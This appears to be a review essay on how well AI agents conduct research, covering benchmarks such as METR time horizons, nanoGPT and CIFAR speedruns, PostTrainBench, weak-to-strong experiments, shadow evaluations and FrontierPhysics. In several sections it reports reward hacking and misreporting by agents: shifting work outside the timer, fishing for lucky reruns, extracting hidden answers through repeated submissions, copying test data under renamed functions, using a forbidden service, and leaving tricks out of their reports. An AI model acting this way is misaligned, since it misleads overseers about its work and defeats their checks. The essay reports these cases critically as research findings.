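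Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should, for example, succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run at an equally difficult two-hour task. In METR's original data, the five frontier models Zhao examined succeeded in both runs more often than this predicts, which is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. The result would fit a rate that rises during a task, but it would also fit if human time were only a loose measure of difficulty. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and both results assume that runs in different batches are independent. Ord's revised curve may still describe average success well, but it is weak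 evidence that agents become steadier as they work.

Retrying also has limited value because agents fail some tasks every time. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts produce at least one success on about 66% of all the tasks, compared with 98% if every task had those odds. The user also needs a verifier to pick out the successful attempt.

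### The main objections, and METR's replies

**The long tasks are few, and most lack human timings.** METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of all 228 tasks lack valid timings. METR's original study used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Timing four people on one 27-hour task would take over 100 hours of paid expert work, and more if some failed.

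METR's co-author concedes that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort the measured speed-up in 2025. But he argues that timing errors have little effect on the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The human times may also be biased in both directions. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes the times too short. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting those attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

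The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models most easily on tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This supports the measured rate of improvement more than the measured length of task that agents can complete. METR also acknowledges that agents' results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

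How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the same ratio held for longer jobs, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR therefore compares its time horizons to what a new hire or freelancer could do.

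**Success on these tasks may not carry over to other work.** Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within software, human time can be a poor measure of difficulty. OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success rate on a set of freelance programming jobs, and METR's co-author writes that he still doesn't know why.

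The newest evidence from workplaces suggests that agents are less capable than the headline horizon implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer than the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. Naam derives the extrapolations from a general index of model capability rather than from METR's own tests of those models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard expected of employees on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

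METR's November report added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR does see improvement. It rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

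## What do agents achieve when a program can score the result?

Agents do their best work when a program can score the result, because they can test hundreds of ideas and discard the failures without waiting for a person. In Karpathy's two-day *autoresearch* run, about 3 percent of the changes helped. At that rate, an agent that tries 100 changes has roughly a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that helps. A person who spent ten minutes judging each change would need about two working days to get through all 100.

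Some scores are a yes or no, such as whether a proof checker accepts the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TheoPhysEval tests AI on 50 unpublished physics problems, and AI solved 98 percent of them for under $3 each. But those problems can be scored only because someone already knows the answers. Other scores are numbers that can keep improving, such as training time, so an agent could beat every known solution.

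### People and agents on the same problems

An early comparison found that agents outscored human experts when time was short but fell behind when more was allowed. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. About a quarter of these attempts matched or beat a strong reference solution, and 18 percent scored zero. With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

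Agents built on GPT-5 still made poor use of long runs. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found in *ResearchGym* that such an agent mostly stopped improving after about nine hours. When they gave its best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent them largely on retries.

Newer models keep improving for days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents got a machine with eight GPUs, a script that trains a model of 124 million parameters, and no internet access. The original script needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry claims 2,600. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Six of the models did as follows:

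| Model | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human entry closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 days |

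No model matched the human entry, but Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Two runs of the same model are about 54 steps apart after a day, so the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could be luck. Fable 5 also then ran three times as long.

On at least one research problem, agents have also done much better than people who had a week. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Here, the "teacher" was a model of half a billion parameters and the "student" had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The score measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

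> gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap between those two figures. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. The comparison was uneven because the agents had 800 hours between them and could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

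In a third comparison, people had time to think but could not run experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could train a model for about 30 minutes, see its score and try again. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas.

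The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the scoring heavily penalizes untested ideas because it takes the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An expert who could see which benchmark was lowering the score might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

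### Where the improvements came from

An agent can improve a score by tuning settings, combining known methods or finding a new idea. Most improvements so far have come from the first two, and running experiments well has mattered more than having unusual ideas.

Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed the new method from each paper's code and left the data, tests and older methods in place. The agent had to beat the best older method. The GPT-5 agent did so in one of 15 runs, on a task about explaining which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. On one version of the main measure, it also beat the published method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the other version, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the older one (0.573). Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the agent's method new. It combines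 the margin behind the model's decision with an existing smoothing technique.

The other runs varied little. More than 20 runs worked on how to keep a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones, and every method followed the same basic approach under a different name. To test whether a lack of ideas was holding the agent back, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the central idea of the withheld method. It still did not beat the older methods. In one run the agent described the idea correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate extra training data produced none.

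GPT-5 is now an old model, but the speedrun results suggest the same is true of newer ones. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The improvements were similar to published techniques, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the model's parameters near the end of training. Most of the models found the same ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully.

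To count as a record, a recipe had to average below 3.27859 over eight runs, not just below the nominal target of 3.28. Luck alone would produce that margin about once in a thousand times, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013 nats between identical runs. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline results with three seeds and retried rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, combinations that a loop like *autoresearch* usually misses.

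**An agent can improve on a record by applying a known technique in a new setting.** CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and the CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train a network to 94 percent accuracy on them as fast as possible on one Nvidia A100 chip. Fable 5 lowered the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, a 7.6 percent improvement, in the best of five runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. The main change was to start training on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels and move up to the full 32 by 32 later, which made the early steps faster. People had long done this with larger pictures, but not in the public CIFAR programs. Four of the five runs used some form of it.

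Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and could not beat the record. Starting from an older program, they reduced its measured time by about 23 percent, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the testers had padded to ensure the program reached 94 percent. Both models considered using smaller images but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly stated that an existing program already used a similar trick.

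In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, agents have mostly relied on the standard method. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to raise a small model's score on one of seven tests, ranging from school arithmetic to health advice. Every agent mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. A few Claude agents added reinforcement learning as a second stage, but most agents focused on the data and the settings.

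In March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. Versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1 percent. Most of the agent's improvement probably came from fixing the format of the answers. Raw models often give a correct answer in the wrong form, and showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised the score to 18.1 percent.

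Newer agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four small models, which scores 4.5 percent in its raw form and 44.8 percent in its developer's finished version. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 percent, closing 79 percent of the gap. The best agent in March had closed 36 percent, but that figure is an average over all four models.

The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably came closest to inventing something. One of the agents' methods checks whether each of the weak teacher's labels fits the way the strong model already represents the text, for example whether texts that the strong model treats as similar have the same label. It then trains the student only on the half of the examples that fit best, which recovered 0.75 of the gap. The parts are standard tools of data analysis, but Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien" and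 think people might not have considered it. For the ten faults, Chen and colleagues had an agent list known families of methods, then sorted every proposal into one of them. This suggests that the proposals were variations on familiar approaches, although sorting them this way could also hide a new approach.

Studies differ on whether agents do better when a person suggests what to try. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction and compared them with nine that chose their own. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. The others soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's written idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. They also found no link between how widely the agents explored and how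 much the scores improved.

These results may be compatible, because a loose direction leads a group of agents to try different approaches, whereas a finished idea commits an agent to something that may not work. In early trials, Wen and colleagues also got much worse results from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. But Chen and colleagues used a newer model, which may have needed less guidance.

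### Whether the improvements hold elsewhere

For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates the winning score, as it does in a long *autoresearch* run. A fair test needs data or models that the agent has not optimized against.

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The cleanest evidence comes from Petri, which simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, because the researchers did not use its results to choose the methods. The chosen methods beat the untrained model there on almost every fault. Beating an untrained model is a fairly low bar, but doing so on all ten hidden benchmarks is unlikely to be luck. Using a variety of scores also mattered, because the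 improvement did not carry over when agents optimized a single benchmark.

Wen and colleagues had more mixed results. They moved two methods from chat replies to mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both, but the second worked only on mathematics, because it depends on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code. The researchers then took one of the top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they got too little information from the larger model because they only asked it to choose A or B, without reasoning first.

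In PostTrainBench, agents sometimes beat the models' developers, but only on a single skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to get 89 percent of function calls right, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Another reached 91 percent with a Hugging Face model, compared with 84 percent for the official version. Rank and colleagues point out that developers have to make one model good at many things, while the agent could focus on one test at the expense of everything else.

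The speedrun records are also narrow. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the techniques would be useful for training real models. The CIFAR record applies to one set of pictures and one type of chip, and the same change might help less on other hardware.

### Raising the score by other means

An agent with hundreds of attempts has many chances to find gaps in the scoring. In the CIFAR runs, the scoring program recorded a 22 percent improvement for Fable 5, but only 7.6 percent remained after an audit. In its best run, the agent had moved work such as preparing the pictures to before the clock started. It had also added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool, which made the next run about nine milliseconds faster. In other runs, it repeatedly submitted equivalent programs in the hope of getting a faster machine.

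The agent's notes described changes to the training method as "genuine", but not the pause or the search for fast machines. In many cases it turned to these tricks after it had declared the work complete and the scaffold had prompted it to keep going. Scripts like the Ralph loop may therefore encourage reward hacking once real improvements run out.

Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers on a separate server, but the agents found a way to extract them. When each example has only two possible answers, an agent can change one prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rises. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about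 ten over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that low would also remove most of the benefit of an automatic score.

PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, and a second model checks each run for violations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores and also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89 percent on function calls, often trained on that test's questions because the public copy labels them "train". Runs the checker catches get the raw model's score, so the 89 percent should come from a clean run if the checker missed nothing.

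An agent can also break a rule by losing track of it. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to write training examples. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the service for this purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

Strict rules can keep such cheating rare, but people have to write them. Chen and colleagues had agents describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results. They used one model to check the code for forbidden data and another to compare the code with the paper. They found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and the number of runs needed for a record, because agents in its earlier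 experiments had abused the statistical test. In the new experiment, a separate model audited every run hourly until Prime Intellect switched it off, after hundreds of reports with no cheating.

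## Can agents answer an open research question?

In the speedruns, an agent could see after every experiment whether it was closer to the target. The overnight brief about short texts gives no such signal. The agent has to decide which experiments would settle the question, and whether a failed one means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak. Someone then has to judge the answer, and few people know a new research question well enough to do that.

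Conference reviewers often don't know a paper's question in depth, and their verdicts are noisy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead relied on researchers who had spent months on a question and had not yet published their answer. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of the researchers' paper, but not the paper, and the researchers grade what it writes as they would a conference submission. Because the findings are unpublished, the agent can't have seen them in training or look them up online.

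### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first is about the personality of a language model. Training a model to sound more cheerful changes its parameters, and the difference between the old and new parameters gives a "direction" towards cheerfulness. The question was whether people can use such directions to break a personality into parts that they can measure and control.

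The second is about models that take a table of labeled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predict the labels of new rows without further training. If the new patients come from a different hospital, the model's accuracy may drop without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct labels for the new rows, and it had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

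Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. The agent had a computer with web access, GPU credits, $3,000 for model use and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It could check its remaining money, GPU credits and time at any point. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and have a subagent, which saw only the finished paper, grade it as a referee would.

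Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the original authors would accept an agent's paper. Their median answer was 30 percent. The authors rejected both:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Table paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
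| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

On the overall scale, a 4 is a borderline accept.

The agents did handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in only three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite.

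Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, was interested in the finding that training a model on the *style* of a malicious assistant did not make it behave maliciously more broadly. Earlier work on training with harmful answers had suggested that it might.

### From six ideas to none in 14 hours

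The agent working on tables considered six approaches. Several used signals from inside the model, such as how strongly it attends to the labeled rows. After 14 hours, the agent had rejected all six, with more than 100 hours left. It spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that no alarm of this kind could work.

The agent carried out the work competently. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing system directory. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse its finding, it rechecked the statistics and found an error. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "weak reject".

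The agent declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. After the extension, it submitted its final version two hours before the new deadline, with another "weak reject" from its own reviewer. It had spent about 40 percent of its money, or roughly $1,200.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed with the agent that the signals it tested don't work in his experience either. But he objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own reviewer had made the same criticism.

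The paper also proposed a simpler alarm based on how confident the model is in its predictions. The alarm ranked a harmful change to the data above a harmless one about 76 percent of the time when the changes were artificial, and 60 percent of the time when they were real. Guessing would give 50 percent. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to one published method or part of another.

### Five recurring failures

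In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that their team spent more than a hundred hours analyzing the logs and identified five failures: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drifting from instructions.

The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. When a quick test of the first gave some encouraging results, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in pilot runs, so they had barred them from writing before hour 48, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

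Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, so discarding ideas quickly left it with the weakest. If an agent has three good ideas and its quick test detects a real effect only 30 percent of the time, it will discard all three about a third of the time.

The agents' data were also poor. The personality agent chose five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful", and its results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words associated with it, using a fixed list. It had trained the models on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise even if little else about their behavior had changed.

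**The agents received good criticism but didn't use it well.** The grading subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. One outside tool, far more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

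A program that reliably recognizes bad research would be useful for training better agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the subagent recognized the faults or would have rejected any paper.

Neither agent ever started over. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and although they reran experiments and added checks, neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Either could have given the question to a subagent with an empty context window and no record of the failed attempts. Both routinely used subagents for other jobs but rarely for this.

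Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The personality agent spent just over a third. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge what an agent can do in an hour because they were trained on text written by people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, far more than a person could.

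The agents also broke plain rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Each agent had credit for one $60 review from the strongest outside tool, and one never used it. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early in the run but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think compaction was part of the cause. Rank and colleagues thought the same about an agent that used a forbidden service in PostTrainBench.

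The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to an early conclusion and can no longer use contrary evidence. Handing the work to a fresh agent every day could help with lock-in, but it would help less with a lack of creativity.

### What two rejections can establish

Two papers are a tiny sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also did two pilot runs and one rerun, and the same kinds of failure appeared in all five runs. The logs are therefore better evidence of how these agents fail than of how often they fail.

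**The graders were not blind.** They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They are also coauthors of the evaluation. Africa at least had his own approach in mind, since he wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he added that he would leave this out of a real review.

Kirgis and colleagues concede that the design is not ideal, but they consider the papers unambiguously poor. They have released the reviews and most of the other material so that outside experts can judge. The main criticisms do not depend much on taste, because a reader can check that the traits were hand-picked, that six failed signals cannot rule out a seventh, and that the papers were too long. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, found many of the same faults.

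A comparison with researchers new to the question, given the same six days and budget, would be more useful. Without one, the scores show only that the agents fell short of a conference standard. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time. In the team's defense, the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, the original authors helped set the budgets, and the agents left much of the money unspent.

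**The scaffold might have caused some of the failures.** A bug in OpenClaw repeatedly crashed the session. After each crash, the repaired scaffold restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files, so the agent lost much of its working record. The session crashed 14 times in the run on tables and five times in the run on personality. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered much, because the two runs had similar faults despite the different number of crashes.

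To test this, they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the review. This fixed the early stopping, but the agent still budgeted badly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The experiments were again underpowered, and the paper contributed nothing new. However, the agent found and used a real dataset in which the data shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

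A fault specific to OpenClaw is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a much better scaffold might still help. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argues that keeping to a budget and deciding when work is good enough are properties of the whole system rather than of the model. The team had tried to improve the scaffold by giving the pilot logs to Claude Fable 5, but Claude made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

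The agents also had to deliver a paper, with no option to report that they had failed, which may have pushed the table agent towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a human researcher would have backed out much earlier and tried something else. A negative paper could still have succeeded. Nguyen praised the agent's paper for being honest about its limitations, and his main complaint was that it claimed far more than six failures could support.

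The core team is known for the view that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence any time soon. Its members disclose this view and recruited coauthors who disagree with it. Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like people who disagree to join the core team for future evaluations. Several findings favored the agents, which is some reassurance that the team did not simply find what it expected. For example, seven collaborators had predicted that the agents would report results selectively, but the team found no significant reward hacking.

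The age of the models may limit these results more than any bias does. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without reasoning first, and its papers were so much worse that the team did not send them to the original authors. A stronger model might therefore make a large difference. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Matching a method the agent had never seen

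Epoch AI tried a different design that doesn't require judging whether a paper is good. In InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a training method that matches the improvement people achieved with a real invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The real invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

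Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 was trained on the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 300 times what the overnight brief allows. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Owen and Bye measured how much of SDPO's gain over that method the models achieved.

Sol's method achieved 35 percent on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed. Sol seems to have reached that result by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

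Both agents raised their reported scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best results. As a hypothetical example, suppose the existing method scores 50 on average, SDPO scores 60, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs of the existing method will score about 51.5 on average. An agent that reports only that run will appear to have achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain without changing the method.

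Averaging the same ten runs could have made the result more trustworthy. The average would be accurate to about 0.3 points, so a reader could tell a real gain of 1.5 points from luck. But an agent that reports the average has to disclose a disappointing result, and both agents were struggling to make progress.

Both agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, which suggests that this was more than a statistical mistake. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described their methods at length as new, though the methods had little effect and drew heavily on earlier work. Owen and Bye think the reruns were likely reward hacking,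 but they are unsure how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

**Knowing the answer helped less than one might expect.** Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in a separate run:

| Agent | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of the gain after adjustment |
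| Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably the paper, from training | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably the paper, from training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Still below the published result |

None of them matched the original. GPT-6 Astra did not mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea, not just finding one, remains a bottleneck. This fits what Garikaparthi and colleagues saw with the older GPT-5.

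The target was demanding, since Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and many human projects of similar size produce nothing worth publishing. No group of researchers attempted the same task with 3,000 GPU-hours, so the 15 percent does not show how agents compare with a typical researcher. That figure also comes from a single invention.

Kirgis and colleagues report that they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's runs, a less restricted version might have done better.

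### Fifty-six physics projects

One invention and two papers are too few to show how often agents succeed. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger sample of 56 tasks, which 42 physicists based on their own research. The original projects took an average of about 270 days. An agent gets a short assignment, like one a professor might give at the start of a project, with no method specified. It has up to ten hours to return numerical results and a paper.

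A program checks the agent's numbers against the physicists' own. A second agent then checks the paper, the code and the record of the run against criteria the physicists wrote. The work passes only if every number is right and it meets every essential criterion. Because the graders already have the answers, the questions are open only for the agent.

You and colleagues tested 22 models, each with three attempts at every task. Six of them did as follows:

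| Model | All numbers correct | Passed overall | Tasks passed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Agents often got the right numbers but failed on the research behind them, so a user who checked only the numbers would have accepted these failed attempts. Among attempts with correct numbers, about 60 percent of Opus 5.5's and about 26 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's also met the essential criteria.

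Retrying helps less than the single-attempt rate suggests, as on METR's tasks. If Opus 5.5 had a 27.4 percent chance of passing every task on each attempt, it would have passed about 62 percent of the tasks at least once, but it actually passed 44.6 percent.

AI solved nearly every problem in TheoPhysEval, where each question states exactly what to calculate, so physics itself does not seem to be the obstacle. You et al. had physicists examine GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts. In 48 percent of them, the agent did not reason rigorously enough, while lack of knowledge was rarely the reason for failure. A typical case is circular checking, in which the agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. The personality agent's word count had a similar weakness.

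In 34 percent of the failures, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what matters. It might understand every source of error in an experiment and still fail to recognize which was largest, or keep adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a fault. Weak use of the literature contributed to 27 percent and failure to follow instructions to 26 percent. One attempt can fail for several reasons.

The grading had errors too. The physicists found that nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts at one level of reasoning effort had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent. You et al. did this only for GPT-6 Astra, so some of the other models' rates may also be too low.

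A physicist could also have written the criteria to make agents fail. To test for this, You and colleagues had the reviewing agent grade the physicists' papers for 33 of the tasks. The papers averaged 96.2 percent on the criteria for written work. People can evidently meet these criteria, although it helps that the same people wrote both the criteria and the papers.

A similar result in machine learning is less well documented. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on 25 research challenges from Synthetic Sciences that gave agents 12 hours, H100 chips and the freedom to design their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell below the target.

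### Where the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether agents can carry out an idea, largely because they define the task differently. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering, meaning they could get experiments to run. Owen and Bye call execution a bottleneck, but they include making a new method work, which also requires deciding whether a bad result is due to the idea, the settings or a bug. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method that works, after several failed experiments, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations discarded their best ideas after quick tests.

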